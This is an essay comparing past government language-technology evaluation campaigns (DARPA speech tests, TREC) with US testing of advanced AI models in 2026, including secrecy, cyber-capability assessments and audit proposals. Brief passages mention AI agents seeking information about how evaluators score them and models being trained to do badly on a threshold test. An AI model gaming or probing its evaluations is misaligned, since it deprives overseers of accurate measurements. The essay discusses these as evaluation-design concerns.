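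Some history supports the argument that testing sustained funding. DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s beat its targets and still ended after five years, while the one that began in the mid-1980s led to decades of further work. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, compare a funding agency to an estate agent, who has to find buyers for what researchers produce. A chart of falling error rates made buyers easier to find. But the historical evidence covers only two programmes, and the second had much better computers.

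Common tasks also changed how researchers worked between official tests. By Liberman's account, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. In 2003 the translation researcher Franz Och automated the process with a program that adjusted a system's settings to raise its score. Church and Hestness recall that this looked risky, since the program might have found bad translations that scored well on BLEU, but it worked remarkably well. However, the automation did not remove BLEU's bias. In NIST's 2005 Arabic test, BLEU ranked five statistical systems above the entry that human judges liked best.

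The best evidence that methods spread comes from TREC, where teams in Massachusetts and Australia adopted the Okapi formula from London. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes another case. When Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked colleagues who knew about search in about 1994, they pointed him to a formula that William Cooper, who had just retired from Berkeley, had published at TREC. Brewer made it the basis of the Inktomi search engine. He might have found Cooper's work anyway, since both men were at Berkeley, but TREC had given Cooper somewhere to test and publish it.

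Spärck Jones (2000), in *Further reflections on TREC*, counts 70 to 80 participants over the first six rounds, about 25 of them from outside North America, and says the sponsors paid only a few. The unfunded teams must have thought taking part was worth the effort, and some did work that others used, such as Okapi.

Regular testing was not enough by itself to produce the kind of gains seen in speech. The Message Understanding Conferences had the same sponsor and much the same method as the speech tests, yet the best scores for extracting events stayed between about 50% and 60% from 1993 to 1998. The tasks changed during that time, so the systems may have improved more than the scores did.

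### Putting a price on TREC

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to estimate what TREC had been worth. Rowe and colleagues first considered asking researchers what they would have spent without TREC, but early interviews showed that the researchers couldn't say, and that many would have worked on something else. The team instead used *contingent valuation*, a survey method economists use to value things without a market price, such as clean air.

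The survey worked like an auction. It offered each respondent an amount and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much to their organisation's research. A "yes" brought a higher amount and a "no" a lower one, until the answer changed. The amount was:

amount = (yearly membership fee + researchers × yearly cost of each × percentage) × years of use

The fee stood for membership of an organisation like the Linguistic Data Consortium, at about $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. Each researcher cost about $146,000 a year, and the percentage started at 50%. Suppose a company had used TREC for five years and had ten search researchers:

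| Offer | Percentage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $4.7 million |
| Next, after "yes" | 70% | $6.1 million |
| Next, after "no" | 25% | $2.8 million |

The first offer in such a survey can influence the final answer, and Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for this. Their figure for the university fee also looks too high, because the Linguistic Data Consortium's staff later put the fee at less than the price of a high-end laptop.

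The results for 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars, were:

| | Respondents' organisations only | Extended to other US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Benefits after discounting | $53 million | $81 million |
| Costs after discounting | $16 million | $16 million |
| Benefits per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Discounting reduces the value of later benefits and costs, here by 7% a year. TREC cost its supporters about $29 million before discounting, a figure that Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also give. The study added about $1 million for participants' travel and fees but left out their working time, on the grounds that they would have been doing research anyway.

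The range from $3.35 to $5.07 shows only the effect of including organisations that did not respond, and is not a margin of error. Both figures depend on the same survey answers. Rowe and colleagues recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and the main association of search researchers, and they acknowledge that this sample was somewhat biased towards people who had benefited. Of the 93 respondents who worked for US organisations, 83% had attended a TREC workshop.

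Most of the benefits also came from very few respondents. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million, but only 28 respondents worked for companies. The companies' reported benefits jumped from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that one or two large firms made a big difference to the total.

The comparison with a world without TREC is weaker still. Rowe and colleagues assumed that nobody would have started a similar programme in 18 years, because nobody was publicly discussing one in the early 1990s, though they thought another government agency might eventually have done so. Spärck Jones had already designed a large test collection in the 1970s, and DARPA wanted one for TIPSTER. If an equally good substitute had appeared in 1998, only about $18 million of the $105 million would count as TREC's contribution.

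The study may also have missed some benefits, because its ratio leaves out search engine users. Respondents estimated that web users could find things about three times as fast in 2009 as in 1999, with hardware held constant, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues considered these guesses too subjective to include. They were right to be careful, because Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but told them that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies.

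TREC probably repaid its costs. It cost about $1.5 million a year, and its benefits exceeded its costs unless survey respondents overstated its value more than threefold. But the survey can't show how much more slowly search would have improved without TREC.

### The gains that did not add up

The RTI survey collected researchers' opinions of TREC. Timothy Armstrong and colleagues at the University of Melbourne instead used TREC's collections to check whether published research was making progress.

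Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, gathered results published at two major conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. The results all used collections from four TREC tracks: the original ad hoc task, web search, the very large Terabyte collection and difficult topics. Because each collection stayed the same, the researchers could compare scores from different years with one another and with the runs teams had originally submitted to TREC.

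*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reports no overall gain on the ad hoc collections over the decade, although dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. Scores should have risen if these improvements had built on one another. Across all four tracks, only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic run from TREC itself.

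The main problem was that researchers often compared their systems with weak baselines. Armstrong and colleagues found that these baselines often scored below the median of the original TREC systems. On the TREC-8 collection, for example, the median run scored 0.260 and the best automatic run 0.330. A researcher could improve a baseline of 0.230 by 10% and report a significant gain, yet still score only 0.253. Another researcher could do the same with a different idea ten years later. Combining the two ideas might not help if both fixed the same weakness.

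This is consistent with Cornell's finding that its search system doubled its scores over the first eight TRECs, because most of that improvement came before the period Armstrong and colleagues studied. The easy gains may have run out. Spärck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, already thought that search had levelled off, with 30% to 40% precision in the part of the ranking that people read. Even people who worked hard on their queries could reach only about 50%.

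The end of the ad hoc task in 1999 may also have contributed to the use of weak baselines. TREC published every team's results together, so weak systems were easy to spot. Researchers who used the old collections on their own could choose an easier comparison. This can't be the whole explanation, since some of the later tracks still had yearly tests, but it suggests that public comparison discouraged weak baselines in a way that a shared dataset alone could not. Critics found weak baselines again about ten years later, in papers on early neural search systems.

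### Better methods, more data or faster computers

A few experiments separate these causes. Cornell ran all eight versions of its system on the same collections, so its gains came from the software rather than from easier tests. Faster computers still helped indirectly, because adding hundreds of words to every query would have been slow on older machines.

Extra data made a large difference in the speech tests. In the 1993 *Wall Street Journal* test with a 5,000-word vocabulary, the best system that could use any training data and language model made 44% fewer errors than the best one under standard conditions. The systems also differed in other ways, so not all of that gap came from data. In the 2024 speaker recognition test, one team used additional training data to cut its detection cost by 39% on recordings from the same type of source.

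The campaigns deserve some credit for the data, since their sponsors paid for many of the recordings and helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium. Computers would have become faster without the campaigns, and Carnegie Mellon's Dragon system was already using the statistical approach to speech in the 1970s.

The campaigns probably did more to help researchers choose between methods and copy the good ones than to produce new ideas. That would still have sped up the field, particularly when each new method needed so much computing time that nobody could try them all.

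### Back in first grade

Some researchers complained that DARPA's programme was like being in first grade again, with somebody telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. They had a point about the workload, since much of what teams built for the fifth Message Understanding Conference, for example, was useful only for its two subjects.

Liberman replies that the method worked and that researchers soon chose to test themselves far more often than DARPA tested them. This answers the complaint about testing but not the one about being told what to do, because someone who runs a sponsor's test every hour is still working on the sponsor's problem.

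Research without tests had its own problems. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to mark papers from their own school of thought up and others down. Researchers also declared problems solved at the end of each grant so they could propose something more ambitious. When Church prepared a paper in 1988 on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him this and every other problem in grammar had been solved. He was nervous about presenting something so basic, but the audience liked having a program that worked.

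### Leaving out the user

Spärck Jones accepted that the tests had improved the technology, especially in speech. But she objected that they measured a system apart from the people using it, writing, "Don't look at the system, look at its role."

She imagines someone looking for documents on modern laser printing. One system puts an article about lasers, with a paragraph on printing, at rank 5. It puts an article about printing, with a very similar paragraph on lasers, at rank 10. A second system returns them in the opposite order. If an assessor has marked both articles relevant, the two systems get the same score. But the score ignores how what the reader learns from the first article affects whether the second is still useful.

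Speech tests had the same weakness, because a lower word error rate might make little difference to the user. A system that misrecognizes part of a caller's request can ask a sensible question and still help as quickly as one that got every word right. Someone searching recorded speech may not need a perfect transcript if they can listen to the recording.

Her review of the first six TRECs made the omission look more serious. The user's request and the system's handling of it had by far the largest effect on the results, yet nearly all the experiments excluded real users.

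Organisers had a good reason to leave live users out of the tests, since DARPA's 1992 trial with them had failed to rank the systems. Spärck Jones agreed that controlled experiments were valuable, but she thought that after a decade of them, the basic search technology was solid enough for researchers to turn to how people used it.

Most researchers seem to have found the tests without users more helpful. In the RTI survey, 77% of those who had used material from TREC's ad hoc task called it very important to their research, compared with 26% for the interactive track. Interactive tests may have been less useful, or researchers may have preferred problems they could score easily; the survey results are consistent with either explanation.

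Church and Hestness describe a related problem that they call "Godfrey's gap", after Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better in standard tests than on his sponsors' real tasks. One cause is that organisers usually draw training and test data from the same kind of material. Users bring topics and ways of speaking that the developers never saw. Funding agencies have tried to reduce the gap with tests in surprise languages and with very little training data.

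### Scores without explanations

Few papers in computational linguistics had a section on evaluation in the early 1990s, but a decade later nearly all did. Church fears that the field takes scores too seriously and that its literature is becoming a "giant leaderboard" on which researchers publish better numbers without explaining why their methods work.

This can happen even if nobody games the test. A paper may accurately report that a new system makes 3% fewer errors without showing which change helped or whether it would help elsewhere. Pierce had complained in 1969 that speech researchers ran no real experiments and learned nothing definite, while Church complains that researchers can learn very little even when they have a definite number.

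Labelling words as nouns and verbs is an example. Programs agree with human annotators about as often as the annotators agree with one another, but they make some mistakes that no person would. When two people disagree, both answers are often reasonable. The usual score treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so it makes programs look as good as people. Church and Hestness suggest having people judge the cases where a program differs from the answer key. Nobody has paid for this on a large scale, because the task has little commercial value.

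They also recommend two checks from psychology, *reliability* (whether a measurement gives consistent results) and *validity* (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Despite their criticism, they think the field is better off with evaluation than it was without it.

Church's criticism applies more to the later leaderboards that only ranked submissions than to the government campaigns, whose workshops also asked teams to explain their systems. Workshop participants were clearly interested in who had come first, too.

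### Did the tests narrow the field?

The tests tended to favour statistical methods, though they did not require any particular method. One reason is that ordinary language is full of ambiguity. If a traveller asks a computer to "list flights from Boston with meals under $200", the grammar allows the $200 to be the price of the meals. A person writing rules has to exclude this reading, and then do the same for thousands of other phrases. A statistical program can learn from examples that such prices usually belong to flights.

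The statistical program always gives an answer, though sometimes a wrong one. If a test contains 100 ambiguous phrases and the most common reading is right for 85 of them, always choosing that reading scores 85%. Hand-written rules that are 95% accurate but cover only 70 of the phrases score about 67%. The rules score lower even though they might be the better starting point for a system that understands language.

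Frequent testing increases this advantage. Developers can often improve a statistical system by adding data and retraining it, while a new rule may interfere with old ones. A team with a test in six months also has little reason to start work that might take five years. New York University's switch from grammatical analysis to pattern matching before the sixth Message Understanding Conference shows how a deadline can favour the simpler method.

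In 2001 Spärck Jones described speech research as having converged on one family of statistical models. Similarly, her TREC review found that statistical search methods did as well as any others, and few teams entered a track on using deeper analysis of language.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson draw on interviews and computational analysis of AI research in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) to argue that, until the late 1980s, researchers and funders treated AI as a basic science and let researchers explore and judge one another's work. After this approach failed and funding fell, the US government pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks with military or commercial value. Benchmarks made it clear what counted as success and helped newcomers contribute quickly, but they also gave researchers less reason to explore ideas that did not raise accuracy.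 Koch and Peterson think this helped produce a field dominated by ever-larger neural networks, with too little work on problems such as explaining a system's decisions or reducing its energy use.

People who count the change as a success can point out that researchers had decades to show that the older approach worked, and that a fair test is supposed to eliminate methods that work badly. Neural networks later replaced the statistical methods of the 1990s after doing better on the same kinds of test, so benchmarks did not protect those methods either. Church and his colleagues had been outsiders who wanted, as he put it, "a seat at the table", and good results helped them get one.

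But Church also thinks they succeeded too well and left little room for anyone else. Many of the early gains came from patterns in a few neighbouring words. In "the flights that leave Boston on Tuesday are full", a program that sees only the two words before "are" can't tell that the verb agrees with "flights". Church expected researchers to return to such problems with more linguistic theory. In 2019 he and Hestness conceded that this had not happened, and that newer neural networks might handle such problems without that theory.

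I think Koch and Peterson are right that the campaigns encouraged the narrowing, but they were only one cause. Neural networks also spread because they worked well and companies had the money and computers to build larger ones. Organisers could also reward other qualities, as NIST did in 1998 with its separate contest for faster broadcast news systems.

The scores show which systems were better at the time, but not what the losing approaches might have become with another ten years of funding, so they can't settle whether the field gave up on those approaches too soon. A sponsor worried about this could keep the tests and set aside part of its budget for projects that don't have to take part.

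## Government testing of AI today, compared with the language campaigns

DARPA tested language technology because it was paying for the research and wanted to know what it was getting. In 2026 governments mostly test finished AI models from companies that don't depend on government funding, in large part because they fear what the models could help people do. NIST still runs open challenges like its old ones, but the highest-stakes tests take place in a small centre within NIST and in the security agencies, and outsiders see much less of them.

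US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order replaces the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name doesn't mean a system is smarter than people, and NIST's website uses it even for programs that spot deepfakes.

### NIST's open challenges

NIST GenAI is the closest current equivalent of the language campaigns. It tests systems that create or recognise machine-made text, images and sound. NIST divides the participants into generators, who produce material with AI models; detectors, who build tools that decide whether an item came from a machine; and prompters, who compete on how well they can steer a model with written instructions.

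Detectors make the same two kinds of mistake as a speaker recognition system, misses and false alarms. Testing them on material from current generators keeps the test up to date but makes scores from different years hard to compare. If detectors miss 10% of machine-written texts one year and 20% the next, either the detectors got worse or the generators got better. NIST could find out by also running the new detectors on the old texts, much as Cornell ran every version of its search system on every TREC collection.

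The programme follows the old cycle fairly closely. After a pilot on text, NIST held a workshop in March 2025 and published the results that June. Rounds on text and on image watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-made pictures) began in October 2026, with more on images and audio to follow. NIST listed the watermark challenge as under way while still promising to publish its evaluation plan.

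NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, instead of setting a common task. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations test a system in a set of "events" and group the data into "blocks" that represent whatever they want to measure. NIST asked for comments on the draft by 6 October.

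A hospital, for example, might test software that writes up consultations, first on recorded conversations and then with doctors at work, and measure both its mistakes and the time it saves. This is close to Spärck Jones's advice that evaluators look at a system's role. But two hospitals that ran different tests couldn't easily compare their results, and the main purpose of a shared task was to make such comparisons possible.

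### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the part of NIST that assesses the most advanced models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in its reports from before autumn 2026.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The two budget comparisons are consistent, since both imply a British budget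 of between $80 million and $90 million.

TREC cost only about $1.5 million a year, but its participants built and ran the search systems themselves. CAISI has to run the models it tests, and in one cyberattack exercise a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days in the job. Chris Fall took over but resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and the Associated Press reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader.

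Its tests have not always had much influence on government decisions either. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities, but that the decision resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. The article also notes that the companies' reports on these models, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work, because the centre may have found problems that the companies didn't mention.

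### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, according to press reports, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials that month and asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had warned businesses in its public reports about security flaws in Chinese models.

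The centre still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of several Chinese models after June, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November the centre released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI model helps someone do a task, which is open for comment until February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

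The list includes no recent report devoted to a US model. The model assessments it shows from the year before June were about Chinese models too, so the halt may have prevented new reports on American models more than it ended an established series. The list does include a joint assessment with the British before a model's release, but this dates from when the centre was the AI Safety Institute.

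Some results on Chinese models have also disappeared. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained in August that the latest assessments did not cover whether the models repeated propaganda or censored their answers. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from the news site The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were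 made.

According to the Associated Press report of November, two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could now affect judgments about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that the centre might change or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

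The optimists have a point. While the centre reported only through the Commerce Department, its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. NIST's language tests weren't independent of their sponsor either, because DARPA's managers could request new tests and change the scoring rules.

But when DARPA, the sponsor, changed the penalty for wrong answers in the air-travel tests, NIST explained the change publicly. If a White House official asked CAISI to soften an unpublished report, nobody outside would know. More influence would help only if the findings reached the president unaltered, and outsiders can't check that without seeing the findings.

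The British institute is a useful comparison because it publishes results even though it is close to the government. It has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### The voluntary framework

Most of the new secrecy surrounds a framework for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency for civilian cybersecurity 60 days to set up a process along these lines:

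1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using a classified set of tests and a threshold for cyber abilities.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

NIST's director has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

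The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

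In late September the president also asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By November the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping to the pact.

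### An assessment the public can read

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what governments can still publish. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results on 23 July, a week after its release. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. Weights can't be withdrawn once people can download them, so a warning after that point would have been much less useful.

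One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

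The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models the institutes had tested finished it in six and seven out of ten.

The assessment states its limits. The network had no defenders, attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the network's designers had deliberately left a way in. The sample was also small, and one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. ExploitBench is also public, so a new model's training data might have included descriptions of some of the flaws it covers.

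To compare models that have taken different tests, the institutes use a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is, then places the models on one scale. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

new odds = old odds × 10^(extra points / 400)

A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. A model with 400 more points would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91% of the time. On a harder task that the first model solves 20% of the time, the extra 400 points would raise the odds from 0.25 to 2.5, a success rate of about 71%.

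The language campaigns could have used a method like this when they made their topics and forms harder from year to year. The method works only if old and new tests share some tasks or models, and it is less reliable when a model is unusually good at one kind of task. Kimi K3's position on the scale came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the others.

### Which features are present

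The table compares three kinds of US testing in late 2026 with the language campaigns:

| Feature | Language campaigns | NIST GenAI | CAISSI's public assessments | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation plan | Usually | Yes, though one was late | Partly, since earlier reports describe the methods | No |
| Neutral scorer | Yes, in most tests | Yes | Independent of developers, less so of the White House | Government agencies |
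| Open results | Yes, though the speaker tests hid team names | Yes for the pilot | For Chinese models, with US models as comparisons | No |
| Participants explain their methods | Yes, at workshops | Workshop after the pilot | No | Unknown |
| Repeated rounds | Usually yearly | Yes | Irregular, as new models appear | Unknown |
| Sponsor that wants to know the truth | Mostly | Probably | Depends on the question | Unclear |

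NIST GenAI and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses sealed data, both keep most of the features of the earlier language campaigns. Neither is used to decide whether a company may release a model. Those features are least common in the tests whose results matter most, though this may be partly unavoidable.

### Secret questions and secret rules

The language campaigns kept test questions and answers secret too, but everyone could read the rules.

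Tests of cyberattacks need more secrecy than that, because a published solution to one of the tasks could show someone how to carry out a real attack. This is a good reason to hide the tasks, but not to hide who runs the tests, which abilities they cover, how many attempts a model gets or what happens if it does well. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter in August asked the administration to explain the public process and standards it uses to limit access to AI models.

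Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. If developers knew exactly which score made a model "covered", they could aim just below it. That would be fine if they did so by making the model less able to attack networks, but not if they only taught it to do badly on the test. DARPA published targets for its translation programme because it wanted teams to aim at them. A government could publish the abilities that worry it but show the exact threshold only to a few outside experts, who could check that it applied to every company.

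Security is also a weak argument for withholding every score. The Kimi K3 assessment already publicly reported that the best models could take full control in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, and readers can understand that result without seeing the attack code. A government might reasonably keep results on an unreleased model secret for a few weeks because they could reveal a company's plans, but that reason mostly disappears after the release.

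### What a neutral scorer now has to do

NIST scored its speech tests with software that compared two texts, and every team could run that software itself. Scoring an AI agent takes more judgment, because the evaluator chooses which tools the agent can use, how long it can work and how many times it can try. For the US models in the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes also turned off the safeguards that ordinary users face, because they wanted to measure the most each model could do.

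An honest but inexperienced evaluator could therefore give a dangerous model a low score. Unlike speech recognisers, the agents may also look for information about how an evaluator scores them. Neutrality still matters, but a test also needs skilled staff and preferably a second team to repeat part of it. The joint work with the British institute may be the best substitute for the old practice of letting every site score its own output and report differences.

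Governments can also share the work with companies. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with CAISSI, about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale tested about 30 models. The models got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models often answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

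DualChem's questions are held out, so developers should not have been able to train on them. But Scale builds testing systems for both governments and private companies, so some of the developers it scores could also be its customers. SRI had a similar conflict in 1992, when it helped prepare answers for the air-travel test while entering its own systems, but other teams could challenge those answers. A private test needs a similar check, such as independent chemists who can inspect a sample of the questions.

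### Few developers, and nobody to order them about

DARPA's contractors had to take the 1992 stress test, but LIMSI, which took no DARPA money, could decline. Leading AI developers in 2026 can all decline US government testing too, because the framework is voluntary and none of them needs a research grant to survive.

This also weakens the rule that participants explain their methods. Speech teams did so partly because the sponsor required it and partly because they learned something in return. AI companies regard much of how they train their models as a trade secret, and because they have only a few serious competitors, explaining their methods would inform the rivals best able to use them. A workshop for AI developers like the earlier ones would probably produce uninformative talks.

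A safety evaluator needs to know which version of a model it received, which safeguards were on and what the company changed before release, but not every detail of how the model was built. Without that information, it may test something different from what the public gets. Governments could make disclosure a condition of buying a company's products, or Congress could require it.

Evaluators, unlike developers, still have good reasons to compare methods. NIST has published a guide to the statistics of testing language models, and an international network of government institutes has published practices that its members agree on and questions they haven't settled. The old workshops could work quite well today if testers explained their methods instead of developers. The draft guide on uplift is a start, because outsiders can criticise the method before anyone uses it to judge a model.

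### Rounds that can't wait a year

A yearly test would miss several generations of models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American centre completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the published assessment covered the company's latest GLM model for only four weeks.

The framework's maximum of 30 days leaves little time to correct mistakes. The centre needed 22 days after the release to assess GLM-5.2, so it could probably finish a similar test within the limit. But in the 1992 air-travel test, appeals and rescoring took another month. If a test could delay a release, the developer would have far more reason to appeal than the speech teams had, and rushing the appeal could leave an incorrect result in place. The evaluator could use older models to settle disputes about the tasks beforehand,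 so that only disputes about the new model's answers remain.

Testing each model when it is released can work as well as yearly rounds, provided the evaluator keeps some tasks the same. The evaluator should also rerun old models when the tasks change. Rerunning is easy with open-weight models, which the evaluator can store, but with closed models it depends on the company keeping the old version available.

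The report on GLM-5.2 shows that a quick evaluation can still be specific. Its appendices describe the benchmarks, the test setup and the statistical method, and CAISI separates its own tests from results that the developer reported. Earlier reports of this kind also give outsiders some idea of how the centre will test the next model, though a plan with fixed rules would be better.

### Does the sponsor want to know?

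DARPA had mixed motives too. Its managers had reason to welcome falling error rates, which helped them defend their budgets. But the agency also had to decide which approaches to fund, and an inflated score would have led it to waste money on a bad system. Unfunded teams and foreign laboratories could compare the official results with their own, which made it harder to mislead people for long.

In 2026 the US government clearly wants to know some things about AI, such as how far behind China is, and officials need an accurate answer even if it is unwelcome. The report on GLM-5.2 found that the model had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about the same cyber ability as a US model from February.

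US models are more awkward to report on. The June order sets two aims, to strengthen security and to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" of American developers. A report that a leading US model was dangerous would put those aims in conflict, and the officials who would have to act on it can also keep it secret. But protecting US companies doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models.

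The higher stakes today make this worse. A bad score in a speech test might have lost a team its funding, but a bad score now could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Companies therefore have reason to lobby over the result, and politicians have reason to want a different one. For this reason, separate groups should run the tests and make the decisions, and each should have to explain itself separately. A government may have good reasons to release a model despite a worrying score, but the public should be able to see that the score was worrying.

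US car safety testing already works somewhat like this. Government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the damage and publish the data. A manufacturer that dislikes the result can't easily persuade the agency to disregard the test.

### Proposals for other arrangements

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress, would write CAISSI's duties into law and authorise up to $20 million for it. According to Transformer, the bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. A law would make it harder to abolish the centre, but officials could still keep its reports secret unless the law required publication.

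A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The audits could still put pressure on developers if they are public, since customers, investors and courts could ask why a company ignored one. If the audits are private, a company could keep a critical report to itself and not act on it.

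In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a different structure, a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for auditors, collect fees from AI companies to pay them, and decide which auditor examines which company. Singh is also one of the critics the Associated Press quoted about CAISSI.

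The last job, assigning auditors, is the most important, because an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting its customer. If the clearinghouse assigns the auditor, the auditor can write a harsh report without losing its next contract. NIST was in a similar position in the speech tests, because its money came from DARPA and not from the teams it scored.

Garcia and Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence, and they want private auditors to make the technical judgments. But the clearinghouse accrediting those auditors would be under direct government oversight, so officials could still influence its choices. Officials would find it harder to pressure several auditors than one small centre, especially if the auditors published their own findings.

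The fees would also be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report could choose not to take part, much as a TREC team can withdraw before submitting a run. Illinois has removed that option for large developers by requiring independent audits from 2028.
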